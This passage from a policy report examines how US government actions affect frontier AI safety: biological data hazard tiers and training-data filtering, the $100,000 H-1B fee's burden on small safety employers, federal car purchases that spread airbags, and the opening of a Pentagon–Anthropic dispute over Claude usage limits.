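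None of these are frontier models in the sense of the most capable general systems. They affect frontier safety because general models can use specialised ones as tools, and the Genesis platform will combine both with robotic laboratories.

### Sorting biological data by risk

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that governments control the most hazardous data before it reaches any developer. Their plan has five Biosecurity Data Levels, ranked by what an AI model might learn from the data.

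| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that threaten animals cross between species or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause illness or resist immunity and medicines |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known forms |

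BDL-0 data would stay open to everyone, and controls would tighten at each level above it. The controls would apply only to new data, because nobody can take back data that is already public. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, notes to an interview with the co-author Jassi Pannu, gives an estimate that about 1 percent of biological data would face extra restrictions.

For the highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments. Approved researchers send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results leave it. Researchers in England already study health records this way through the OpenSAFELY service. For AI, the environment would also have to stop researchers from exporting full models trained on the most hazardous material. Nobody has yet run a very large training job under such rules.

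Bloomfield, Black and colleagues argued for the proposal in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026). More than 100 researchers had backed data controls after a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous, so some guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

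A related plan, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), would instead grade the AI tools by risk and check who uses them. The two approaches complement each other, because controls on tools help when the dangerous model already exists and controls on data make it harder to build another.

The Genesis Mission could adopt the data levels without a new law. The order already requires the Energy Secretary to plan how to bring in datasets from other agencies and universities, with risk-based security measures. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) argues that the federal government can safely open biological data only with managed access. The platform also resembles a trusted research environment, with vetted users working on secure federal machines, but it has no rule on which trained models may leave.

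### What open science would lose

The COVID-19 pandemic is the hardest case for the proposal. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genome in January 2020, and laboratories around the world began designing vaccines and tests within days. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia scientist who otherwise praises the data levels asks how they would have worked in those weeks.

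Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That helps only once officials recognise the outbreak, and scientists need the data most while they are still deciding whether there is one. It may also release the wrong data, because vaccine designers can depend on earlier work on related pathogens. In 2020 they drew on years of research on related coronaviruses, including the discovery of how to hold the virus's spike protein in a stable shape. Under the data levels, scientists would have to apply for access to some new research of that kind until an emergency began. The harm would depend on whether the approval office had enough funding and staff to decide quickly.

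Another difficulty is deciding how much data to control. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the non-profit behind the tools proposal, considers it an open question whether controlling data on human pathogens will be enough. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings warn in *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) that huge collections of ordinary genomes may add to dangerous capability when a developer combines them. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that their upper levels protect. If models keep getting better at this, restricting 1 percent of the data will do little, and restrictions wide enough to work would make biology a much less open science.

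Controls also require someone to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. A famous university will pass easily, but a hospital laboratory in a poor country may not, even though it could be the first to see a new disease. A national rule does not bind a foreign laboratory that publishes the same measurements.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that restricting a small amount of data could help keep models open. One reason developers hesitate to release open models is that others could add the dangerous knowledge that training left out. If that knowledge is hard to obtain, releasing the model is less risky. O'Brien and colleagues' results give this argument some support, since their models resisted a good deal of later training. But the argument applies only to knowledge that isn't already public, and virology has decades of open literature.

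### Datasets built for safety work

Governments can also pay for data that helps safety researchers. Shared test sets are the simplest example, because every laboratory can use the same good test to compare safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues needed WMDP to measure how well their filter worked. They then released their models and filtering code, so others can study how a model that lacks dangerous knowledge differs from one that has only learned to refuse.

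Test sets lose value once their questions are public, because developers may train on them by accident or on purpose, and shortcuts such as picking the longest answer spread. Some safety data is also too hazardous to publish. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed, and researchers must apply for access to the collection of papers that accompanies WMDP-Bio. A public safety dataset may therefore need the same managed access as the data it helps to control.

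Capability tests can also serve safety. *ViroBench* (2026) measures how well genomic models classify viruses and identify the species they infect. A regulator could use such a test to check whether leaving viruses out of a model's training data had limited these abilities.

Records of AI incidents have weaker public support. A non-profit group maintains the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. Both rely mostly on news reports, so they miss failures that companies keep to themselves. The American government's public catalogue of known software flaws, which companies and defenders everywhere use, is a stronger model. But even that is fragile, since the federal contract behind its numbering system came within a day of lapsing in April 2025 before the government extended it.

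One percent of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion would pay for 250 test sets at WMDP's price. The White House has earmarked part of the money for specialised scientific datasets, and NIST, the federal standards agency, joined the mission in August through its AI centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). But the executive order does not call for safety data, so safety data will have to compete with fusion and new materials for the same funds.

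Opening government data without sorting it by hazard probably erodes frontier safety slightly, but the evidence is thin because the Genesis Mission is new and its order does not settle the terms of many agreements. Leaving a narrow class of dangerous biology data out of training probably raises safety. The evidence is moderate because the experiments were controlled but used models much smaller than those at the frontier.

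## The 100,000-dollar fee on H-1B visas

AI developers need people who know how to use their chips and data, and many of those people come from abroad. The H-1B is the main American visa for hiring them. It lasts three years, and employers can extend it to six. Companies compete for 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, 20,000 of them reserved for people with advanced degrees. Universities, non-profit research organisations and government laboratories can hire outside that cap.

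In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump said companies had used the programme to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. Unlike most competitiveness measures, the fee makes a scarce input, skilled labour, more expensive. It matters for safety because $100,000 is a trivial sum for a frontier developer but a large one for most of the outside organisations that check these developers.

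### Who pays

The fee covers fewer people than the headlines suggested. It applies mainly to workers outside the United States who have no valid H-1B visa, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's guide *Presidential Proclamation Imposes $100,000 Fee on Certain H-1B Petitions* (2025). Harvard International Office's *Additional updates on the presidential proclamation affecting H-1B visas* (2025) states that an employer owes nothing when a foreign student already in the country switches to an H-1B, or when a current worker extends a stay. Raymond notes that former students make up a large share of new H-1B workers.

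Universities' exemption from the annual cap does not exempt them from the fee. A university that recruits a professor from Delhi on an H-1B owes the $100,000, as a company would.

To get a national-interest exception, employers must show that no American can fill the job and that charging the fee would significantly undermine American interests. Taft's *Updated Guidance*, from another law firm, expects very few to qualify. The American Immigration Council's *USCIS Implements the H-1B Proclamation $100,000 Fee* argues that the immigration agency, USCIS, reads the exception far more narrowly than the proclamation does. A safety evaluator could apply, but it would be asking officials who approve almost nobody to treat its work as a national interest.

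### A lottery weighted by wages

Employers want far more H-1B visas than the cap allows, so the government holds a lottery. Until 2026 the lottery ignored pay. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rule that took effect in February 2026 enters each worker one to four times, from once for a level I (entry-level) wage to four times for a level IV (top) wage. The levels are based on how the offered wage compares with others in the same occupation and area.

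| Wage level | Entries | Chance in one lottery | Chance of winning at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old lottery, any wage | 1 | 30% | 65% |
| Level I | 1 | 15% | 39% |
| Level II | 2 | 31% | 67% |
| Level III | 3 | 46% | 84% |
| Level IV | 4 | 61% | 94% |

The single-lottery chances are the department's estimates from when it proposed the rule. The last column assumes they stay the same for three years, which is about how long a foreign science graduate can usually work in the United States before needing another visa.

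A frontier developer pays even junior researchers enough to reach the top wage level. A small safety group that pays a recent graduate an ordinary wage gets one or two entries in the visa lottery. Well-funded evaluators that match industry salaries do as well as Anthropic, so the rule favors employers that can pay more, regardless of what the researcher will work on.

Competition for the visas is also falling. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) reports a 92 percent drop in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, which used to enter the lottery in large numbers. This drop improves the odds for the remaining employers, including frontier developers.

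### The courts and the replacement fee

A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025. But on June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged it, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported. He held that the payment was a tax that Congress had never authorised. An appeals court refused in July to suspend his ruling.

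In September, Trump nevertheless extended the fee to September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Twelve days later, a California judge partly granted a preliminary injunction against it. IANS's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026) describes an October 20 court filing that listed appeals pending in three circuits. In that filing, the government itself said that the Massachusetts injunction applied universally. A hearing on pausing the California case is set for January 14, 2027. So as of December 2026, the fee has been extended but is blocked in practice, and an appeals court could revive it.

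The administration has meanwhile tried another legal route. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap. DHS calls this cost recovery, which immigration law allows, but the costs include those of the border agency and the immigration courts, so employers would help pay for much of the immigration system. Bloomberg News' *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026) covers the legal doubt about whether a charge this far above the cost of handling a petition is still a fee.

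For safety, the important change is who pays. The 2025 fee applied to universities that hired from abroad but not to students already in the country. The 2026 proposal would charge for students who take their first job at a company, and exempt universities and non-profit research organisations because their petitions fall outside the cap.

In October DHS also proposed a $70,000 fee for foreign students who work in their field after graduating, plus $30,000 for those in science and technology, according to Law360's *DHS Eyes Up To $100K Foreign Student Work Program Fee*. If both rules became final, keeping one computer science graduate could cost $203,265 before salary.

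### What visa lotteries reveal about employers

Most claims about H-1B workers rest on comparisons between places or companies that hire many of them and others that hire few. *Comment to DHS's NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265 on All H-1B Visa* (Shen 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites an estimate that 100 additional H-1B workers support 183 additional American jobs. That estimate compares states over time, but employers in a booming state hire more foreign and American workers alike. The visa lottery avoids this problem because, among employers that apply, only chance separates winners from losers. Later differences between them therefore show the effect of the visa.

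In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022) matched applicants in the H-1B lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 to tax records and approved patents. Winning an extra visa had no significant effect on patenting, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a moderate one. Firms' total employment rose modestly at most, so the new H-1B worker largely replaced someone else the firm would have hired. They also found some evidence of lower average pay and higher profits.

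Those early lotteries covered only petitions that arrived on the day the cap ran out, which limits the evidence because firms that filed late may have needed the worker less. A later study by Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2024) used the first large lottery, in 2007, and Census records on employers and their staff. Firms that won grew more and were more likely to survive, without displacing American graduates overall. The gains were larger at small, skill-intensive firms.

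Reliance on the visas is clearest among start-ups. In *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (2022), Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner found that young companies with a larger share of their petitions selected in the visa lottery were more likely to raise outside money, to go public or be acquired, and to earn patents and citations.

Large multinationals can also hire abroad instead. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon 2024) estimates this effect using the visa lotteries and the sharp cut in the visa cap in 2004. For each H-1B they were refused, American multinationals hired about 0.4 people abroad, and the most international ones hired about 0.9. Much of the hiring went to Canada, India and China.

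These studies suggest that losing a visa would barely affect a frontier AI developer. It has many other applicants, like the firms that Doran and his co-authors studied, and offices abroad, like Glennon's multinationals. A five-person interpretability start-up has neither. The evidence is weakest for extending these findings from start-ups to safety groups, because none of the studies covers non-profits or AI laboratories, and patents are a poor measure of safety work, which researchers mostly publish.

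### Where safety researchers come from

Nobody seems to have counted AI safety researchers by country of birth, so the nearest evidence concerns AI researchers in general. IFP, a Washington think tank that favours skilled immigration, reported in 2025 that most PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

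Safety research may draw on a different mix of native-born and foreign-born researchers. *The state of global AI safety research* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024) used a broad definition of safety and found American authors on about 40 percent of safety papers and Chinese authors on about 12 percent. Authors' addresses don't show where they were born, but the field recruits from the same graduate programmes as the rest of AI, so its researchers in America are probably not mostly native-born. Shen puts international students at about 56 percent of enrolment in computer science master's programmes at top American universities.

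The AI safety field is small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worldwide worked on AI safety full-time, about 600 of them on technical research. The estimate includes non-profits and the safety teams at frontier developers, but probably misses many academics.

A rough guess from these numbers is that employers would owe the 2025 fee for about 27 recruits a year. This assumes that 60 percent of the 1,100 work in the United States and that their number grows by a quarter a year, which makes about 165 new posts. It also assumes that half of those posts go to foreign citizens and that a third of those people are abroad when they get the offer. The true number could easily be half or twice 27, and some recruits could use another visa. The O-1, for people with extraordinary ability, has no cap and no $100,000 charge, and universities often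 bring in postdoctoral researchers on the J-1 exchange visa.

Twenty-seven fees come to $2.7 million. A single donor could pay that for the whole field, and Anthropic spends that much on compute in a little over half an hour. So if the fee does keep safety researchers out, it will be because small employers lack the cash or the lawyers, and a modest grant programme could fix that.

### The same fee on different budgets

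The burden depends on what the employer pays the worker and how long the worker stays. The salaries below are illustrative.

| Recruit from abroad | Annual salary | Fee as share of pay over 3 years | Over 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| University postdoctoral researcher | $70,000 | 48% | 24% |
| Researcher at a small safety group | $150,000 | 22% | 11% |
| Researcher at a frontier developer | $500,000 | 7% | 3% |

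These shares understate the burden on a small employer, which pays the fee at the start and may not keep the recruit. Under the 2025 guidance, a worker already in the United States can move to a new employer without triggering the fee. A safety group could pay $100,000 to bring someone from Bangalore and lose that person a year later to OpenAI, which would pay no fee. This gives small groups a reason not to recruit from abroad, and frontier developers some reason to let others do it.

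In its analysis of the August proposal, which Shen quotes, DHS found that the new fee would exceed 1 percent of annual revenue for about 11,051 small employers, or 76 percent of the small employers that filed petitions under the cap in the 2025 fiscal year. For an employer that files a single petition, the fee exceeds 1 percent if revenue is below about $10.3 million. Many safety organisations are in that range.

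The two fees would hurt different parts of the safety field:

| Employer | 2025 fee (blocked) | August 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Pays for recruits from abroad, barely notices | Pays for every new lottery hire, barely notices |
| Safety start-up run for profit | Pays for recruits from abroad | Also pays for graduates of American universities |
| University | Pays for H-1B recruits from abroad | Pays nothing |
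| Non-profit evaluator that counts as a research organisation | Pays for recruits from abroad | Pays nothing |
| Non-profit that does not | Pays for recruits from abroad | Also pays for graduates of American universities |

The last two rows depend on a legal definition. A group that mainly does research has a good case for the cap exemption, while one that mostly trains people or advises governments may not. If the August proposal became final, it would do the most harm to for-profit evaluators trying to hire graduates. It would also make it harder for foreign academics to move to industry. Someone on a university's exempt visa who joins a company has to enter the lottery, and the company would then owe the $103,265.

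### Petitions since the fee

Employers mostly stopped recruiting from abroad rather than pay the fee. According to Shen, DHS acknowledges that petitions for workers applying at American consulates fell by more than 90 percent. Raymond reported in July that few employers had paid. Neither source breaks the numbers down by industry, so they don't show whether AI laboratories were among the few that paid.

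The fall in petitions is weaker evidence about safety research than it seems. Part of it comes from outsourcing firms, hospitals and schools. Some employers probably held back petitions, hoping a court would strike down the fee. Others will have hired the same people as students, on O-1 visas or at a foreign office.

DHS expects the August fee to leave the total number of visas unchanged, and its projected revenue of $8.8 billion is 85,000 petitions times $103,265. Shen objects that this rests on a simulation rather than on how employers have behaved. DHS could still be right about the total, because demand has been so far above the cap that many employers could drop out before any visa went unused. The visas would then go to the employers best able to pay. That is the worse outcome for frontier safety, because the richest AI employers are the frontier developers and most of their researchers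 work on capability.

### What Britain and China offer instead

Britain's Global Talent visa is for leading or promising people in research, the arts and digital technology. Applicants need an endorsement from a recognised body but no job offer. In 2025 the application cost £766 and the health charge £1,035 a year, so a five-year visa cost a researcher about £6,000, less than a tenth of the American fee. The government also set up a £54 million fund in 2025 to cover the moving and research costs of selected scientists.

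Britain is an unusually good alternative to the United States for safety researchers. Google DeepMind is based in London, other frontier developers have offices there, and UK AISI hires technical staff for the government. If the fee keeps researchers out of Berkeley, they can do similar work in London, often with the same collaborators.

In October 2025, China introduced its K visa for young foreigners with science and technology degrees, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. Officials described it as a visa for research, exchange and starting businesses, but the first announcements did not make clear whether holders could take an ordinary job. Chinese graduates who were struggling to find work complained about it. Language and politics will limit its appeal to many Western-trained safety researchers, but will matter less to Chinese scientists who already have family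 and colleagues there.

### Do talent visas help safety at all?

An easy visa also brings in capability researchers, and far more of them than safety researchers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model can help analyze the effect, assuming researchers raise a developer's productivity in the same way published findings do. If newcomers split between safety and capability work in the same proportion as existing researchers, both kinds of productivity rise by the same percentage, and safety improves only if the tradeoff θ is below 1. If θ is above 1, which is plausible for the gravest dangers, a general talent visa makes developers less safe, and a fee that kept out everyone equally would improve safety.

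The $100,000 fee deters poorer employers more, and among organisations that work on frontier AI, these are disproportionately universities and safety groups. That is the main reason to think the fee harms safety whatever the value of θ. The argument would fail if the universities the fee deters mostly did capability research, as many of their computer science departments do.

Another objection is that a researcher who stays in Toronto or goes to London can still work on safety, and Glennon's results suggest that some of the jobs simply move. This is a strong reason not to count every lost visa as a loss. But location affects what people achieve. Agarwal, Ganguli, Gaulé and Smith (2023), in *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, studied medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. They found that medallists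 who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved elsewhere, even allowing for their teenage scores. Some of that gap surely reflects ambition and other qualities that a contest at 17 doesn't measure. Location also matters for safety research because the best models and the people who trained them are mostly in California.

Security is the most serious argument for restricting foreign hiring. IFP, which wants more visas for AI researchers, notes that foreign nationals have stolen trade secrets from leading AI laboratories. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of taking confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he was planning a business in China. Theft also threatens safety, because a thief who obtains a model can strip out its safeguards, and a rival who catches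 up by stealing makes the race closer.

A fee is a poor defence against theft, because the frontier developers that hold secrets worth stealing can always afford it. IFP instead recommends tying federal help for data centres to security requirements, with the government helping to screen staff. Screening would also catch citizens who sell secrets, and it would leave universities and small evaluators, which rarely hold frontier models, free to recruit.

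The fee probably erodes frontier safety slightly, because hiring the same researcher would take a much larger share of an outside safety group's budget than of a frontier developer's. There is moderate evidence that visas matter more to small employers than to large ones, but the evidence on safety itself is weak, since no study has followed safety researchers and the courts have blocked the fee.

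## Federal car purchases and the airbag

A government can refuse to buy unsafe versions of a product. The American government did this with cars in the 1960s, and in the 1980s it paid extra for cars with airbags. Both cases are evidence on whether a safety feature bought for officials reaches everyone else.

Carmakers of the time believed safety did not sell. Ford built its 1956 advertising around safety, and Chevrolet easily outsold it early in the model year. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) reports that many in the industry blamed the safety campaign, though some Ford executives thought sales would have been lower without it. Albaum was an officer of an insurance company that supported airbag rules, so his judgements on those rules need some caution.

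### The 1964 law and its 17 devices

Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, wanted the government to specify safety features for its own cars. The House passed his bill in three successive Congresses. The Senate passed it in 1964, after a committee chairman traded his support for Roberts's help with a bill on medical care for fishermen.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred federal agencies from buying a passenger vehicle without the "reasonable passenger safety devices" chosen by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The law exempted vehicles for combat and field training. GSA had a year to publish its standards, and carmakers then had a year and 90 days to meet them. A company that disliked the terms could stop selling to the government.

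The General Services Administration (GSA) issued standards for 17 devices on June 30, 1965, to take effect on September 28, 1966, in time for the 1967 models. The standards were short. GSA's *Dual operation of brake system for automotive vehicles* (1965) is one page long, and its *Impact absorbing steering wheel and column displacement for automotive vehicles* (1965) is three.

| GSA standard | What federal cars needed | Later national standard on the subject |
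|---|---|---|
| 515/2 | Padded instrument panel and visors | 201, occupant protection |
| 515/4 | Steering wheel and column that absorb impact | 203 and 204, steering columns |
| 515/5 | Safety door latches and hinges | 206, door latches |
| 515/9 | Dual brake system | 105, hydraulic brakes |

### From purchase terms to national rules

Two weeks after GSA published its list, Senators Abraham Ribicoff and Robert Kennedy pressed the heads of the big carmakers to put the devices on cars sold to the public, or at least to offer them. By the time the government considered a national steering-column rule, every General Motors car and some Chryslers already had columns that would meet it, according to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978).

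In September 1966 Congress created a national system of car safety standards and gave officials little time to write the first ones. They relied on GSA's standards and a list that the manufacturers had drawn up. Bunch and Kubacki list 22 original standards for passenger cars, and 16 of them came wholly or partly from GSA's. The steering-column rule, rewritten from GSA's version, limited the force on the chest to 2,500 pounds when a body hit the steering wheel at 15 miles per hour.

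The industry supported all but one of the original standards. The exception was a rule on wheel nuts and discs, which had no research behind it. This assessment comes from Arch Doty, who had monitored the standards for the carmakers' association, so it reflects the industry's view. He rated the later standards less favourably, and the regulator had devised many of those itself instead of basing them on equipment already on the road.

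Much of this would have happened without the 1964 law. Manufacturers had worked on energy-absorbing steering columns for more than eight years before the national rule. They made front lap belts standard in 1964 after New York State passed a law on them, and all standard cars already had the door latches that the national rule required. The hearings and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* also put pressure on the companies. GSA's deadline probably made a few devices spread faster. GSA's clearer contribution was a set of written, testable requirements that the new regulator could adopt within months.

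### An order for 5,000 airbags

Airbags protect people without any action on their part, and only 14 percent of drivers in a survey of American cities wore seat belts in 1983. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, had spent the 1970s trying to require either airbags or belts that fastened automatically. It issued a rule in 1977, but its new head, Raymond Peck, cancelled it in 1981 before it took effect. He argued that carmakers would choose cheap automatic belts, which owners would detach. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had not justified the cancellation.

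Peck still thought airbags would save lives, and Ford was still paying for a mothballed pilot plant that could make cars with them. He and Ford's safety director worked out a plan for GSA to invite bids for 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags. The government announced the plan in April 1983, and a year later Ford agreed to supply the cars as 1985 Tempos.

Albaum gives the price as $7,000 a car. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) estimated that the airbag added $1,050 per car, or about $5.25 million for the whole order, which NHTSA paid. At the delivery in February 1985, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped manufacturers would offer airbags to the public and private companies would buy similar fleets (*Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, 1985). The Defense Department bought another 300. In 1987 GSA ordered 1,500 more for $12 million,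 or $8,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

NHTSA investigated the crashes. In *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, its analyst Vernon Roberts (1989) counted 126 crashes in which a Tempo's airbag inflated, over about 250 million miles of driving. Eleven drivers in these crashes had moderate or serious injuries, and none was known to have worse ones. One driver died in another crash, when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour, which destroyed the car's electrical system before the airbag could inflate. One airbag went off in a parked, empty car.

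These numbers were too small to show how many lives airbags save, as GAO had warned before the cars arrived. At the American death rate of the time, about 2.4 per 100 million miles, 250 million miles would produce about six deaths, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. One death is too few for a useful comparison with that figure. The fleet did show that Ford could build the airbags and that they worked reliably in daily use.

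### How airbags reached ordinary buyers

Few private customers bought the airbag at first. Ford offered it as an $830 option on the 1986 Tempo and its sister car, the Mercury Topaz. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, had assumed that about 17,500 buyers would choose it in 1986. By May 1987 only 1,453 had, fewer than a third of the government's first order. Ford then temporarily cut the price to $295.

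Regulation gave carmakers a stronger reason to continue. In July 1984 Dole had brought back the requirement for automatic protection, to be phased in from the 1987 models, but it would lapse if enough states passed strong seat belt laws. Many states passed laws, but too few met her criteria. Carmakers could still comply with automatic belts alone. In 1986 Ford asked NHTSA to keep accepting cars with a driver airbag and an ordinary passenger belt, because Ford had not solved the problems of passenger airbags. NHTSA agreed in March 1987 to accept them until September 1993. Ford had said that if NHTSA agreed, it would probably put driver airbags in most of its American-made family cars by the 1990 model year.

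Chrysler announced in May 1988 that it would make driver airbags standard equipment, and Ford followed a month later. More than 500,000 new cars had driver airbags in the 1989 model year, and 2.3 million, or 27 percent of all new cars, had them in the 1990 model year. In December 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats, and by 1995 almost all new cars had at least one.

NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 4,330 lives in 2019 and 70,059 in total, according to IIHS. It credits all its vehicle standards together with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. That figure includes deaths prevented by brakes, door latches and steering columns whose standards developed from GSA's list.

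Albaum reports that, before 1998, passenger airbags were estimated to have killed more children under 13 than they saved. The bags inflated too forcefully because the government's crash test required them to protect adults who were not wearing seat belts. The federal Tempos had airbags only on the driver's side, so their crash record could not have revealed this danger.

### Would airbags have come anyway?

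The economists Mannering and Winston argue in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (1995) that the market worked. They found that carmakers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing to pay as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. Albaum replies that their account leaves out the 1980s, when airbags would probably have disappeared without government support.

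The two accounts are partly compatible, since drivers can only hear about real crashes if someone has already bought the cars. But the government was not the only early buyer. Mercedes-Benz was selling out of its optional driver airbags by mid-1984 and made them standard on all its American models two years later. It sold about 85,000 cars a year in the United States, many times the size of the federal fleet. Peck had urged the company to bring airbags to the country, but no federal purchase was involved. Good news about airbags would therefore have spread without the Tempos, though perhaps as news about a luxury feature.

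The order's most plausible effect was to keep Ford, a mass-market manufacturer, working on airbags while the rule was stalled. Ford then had working airbags on a family car when it asked NHTSA for the 1987 concession. Other companies might have done the same a little later, since Dole's rule gave them all a reason to, and nobody can measure how much difference the order made.

If the order brought the whole spread of airbags forward by even one month, it eventually saved about as many lives as airbags now save in a month, or around 360.

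### City halls and green buildings

Comparing many governments can separate the effect of a purchase from other causes better than the history of one purchase can. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme. These rules did not apply to private developers.

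They compared 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size and with similar demand for the Toyota Prius, a sign of environmental concern. Between 2001 and 2008, private developers in the cities with a purchasing rule registered about 30 percent more buildings for certification. These cities also had about 22 percent more architects, contractors and other professionals with LEED accreditation, though that result was only marginally significant. Neighbouring cities without a rule had 12 percent more private registrations than similar cities elsewhere.

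The evidence is weaker when each city is compared with its own past. The effect in cities with a rule was still positive but no longer statistically significant. It remained significant in the larger group of neighbouring cities, but accreditation there was already rising faster before the rules took effect, perhaps because professionals expected them.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules solved a problem in which developers were waiting for trained professionals, who were themselves waiting for customers. The city became a guaranteed customer for the professionals. The effect was no stronger in greener cities, which is evidence against the rules having worked mainly by raising awareness. Ford faced a similar problem because it needed orders to justify producing airbags, and buyers needed experience with airbags.

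Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where government is a small customer, buyers gain little directly, or the standard is already mature. They also say that suppliers who would have done more may stop at the minimum the government sets.

### What a government buyer needs

Both car programmes depended on requirements that an inspector could check, such as whether a steering column kept the force below 2,500 pounds. But a clear test can still measure the wrong thing, as the test for unbelted adults did. There is not yet an agreed, comparable number for the danger that a frontier model poses, so a purchase requirement for safeguards would have to rely on evaluations that are easier to dispute.

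The buyer also has to cover the extra cost. *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg 1968) reports that in 1968, when GSA was enforcing its safety requirements under a $1,500 price limit on sedans, only one manufacturer bid for an order of 3,177. In 1985 the government paid for the airbags and got them. The order was only about one in 2,000 of the passenger cars sold in a year, but it was enough to restart an existing plant. Ford had hoped that private fleets would raise the total to 35,000 cars. A buyer whose order is small next to the supplier's other business would need to find a similarly cheap first step.

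The improvement must also reach other customers. A carmaker saves money by building one version for everyone, so equipment designed for government cars tends to reach other buyers too. Keeping separate safeguards for a government customer costs an AI developer less than building separate versions costs a carmaker, so a contract would also need to cover the models the public uses.

Finally, regulation has to follow a purchase requirement, because the requirement binds only companies that want the sale. Once national standards existed, GSA seems to have stopped requiring more than they did. In 1970 the NTSB, the federal transport safety board, urged it to "again undertake" more advanced standards for government cars, so that regulators could learn from them before applying them to all carmakers.

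Federal purchases raised car safety, mainly by giving regulators tested requirements and keeping a mass-market airbag in production. There is moderate evidence that these purchases sped up adoption, but only weak evidence, based on analogy with cars, that purchase requirements would raise safety at frontier AI developers.

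## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

The federal car programmes raised safety partly because the government asked for more safety than the market offered and paid for it. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, instead used its buying power to seek fewer safeguards. It told Anthropic to drop limits on how the military could use Claude and punished the company when it refused.

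### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI won agreements of the same size that month, and OpenAI had won one in June. Anthropic now spends $200 million on compute in less than two days.

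Military users worked mainly with Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work with looser terms than the commercial product. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

Both limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either one.

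### The demand and the penalties

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

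Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the limits, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

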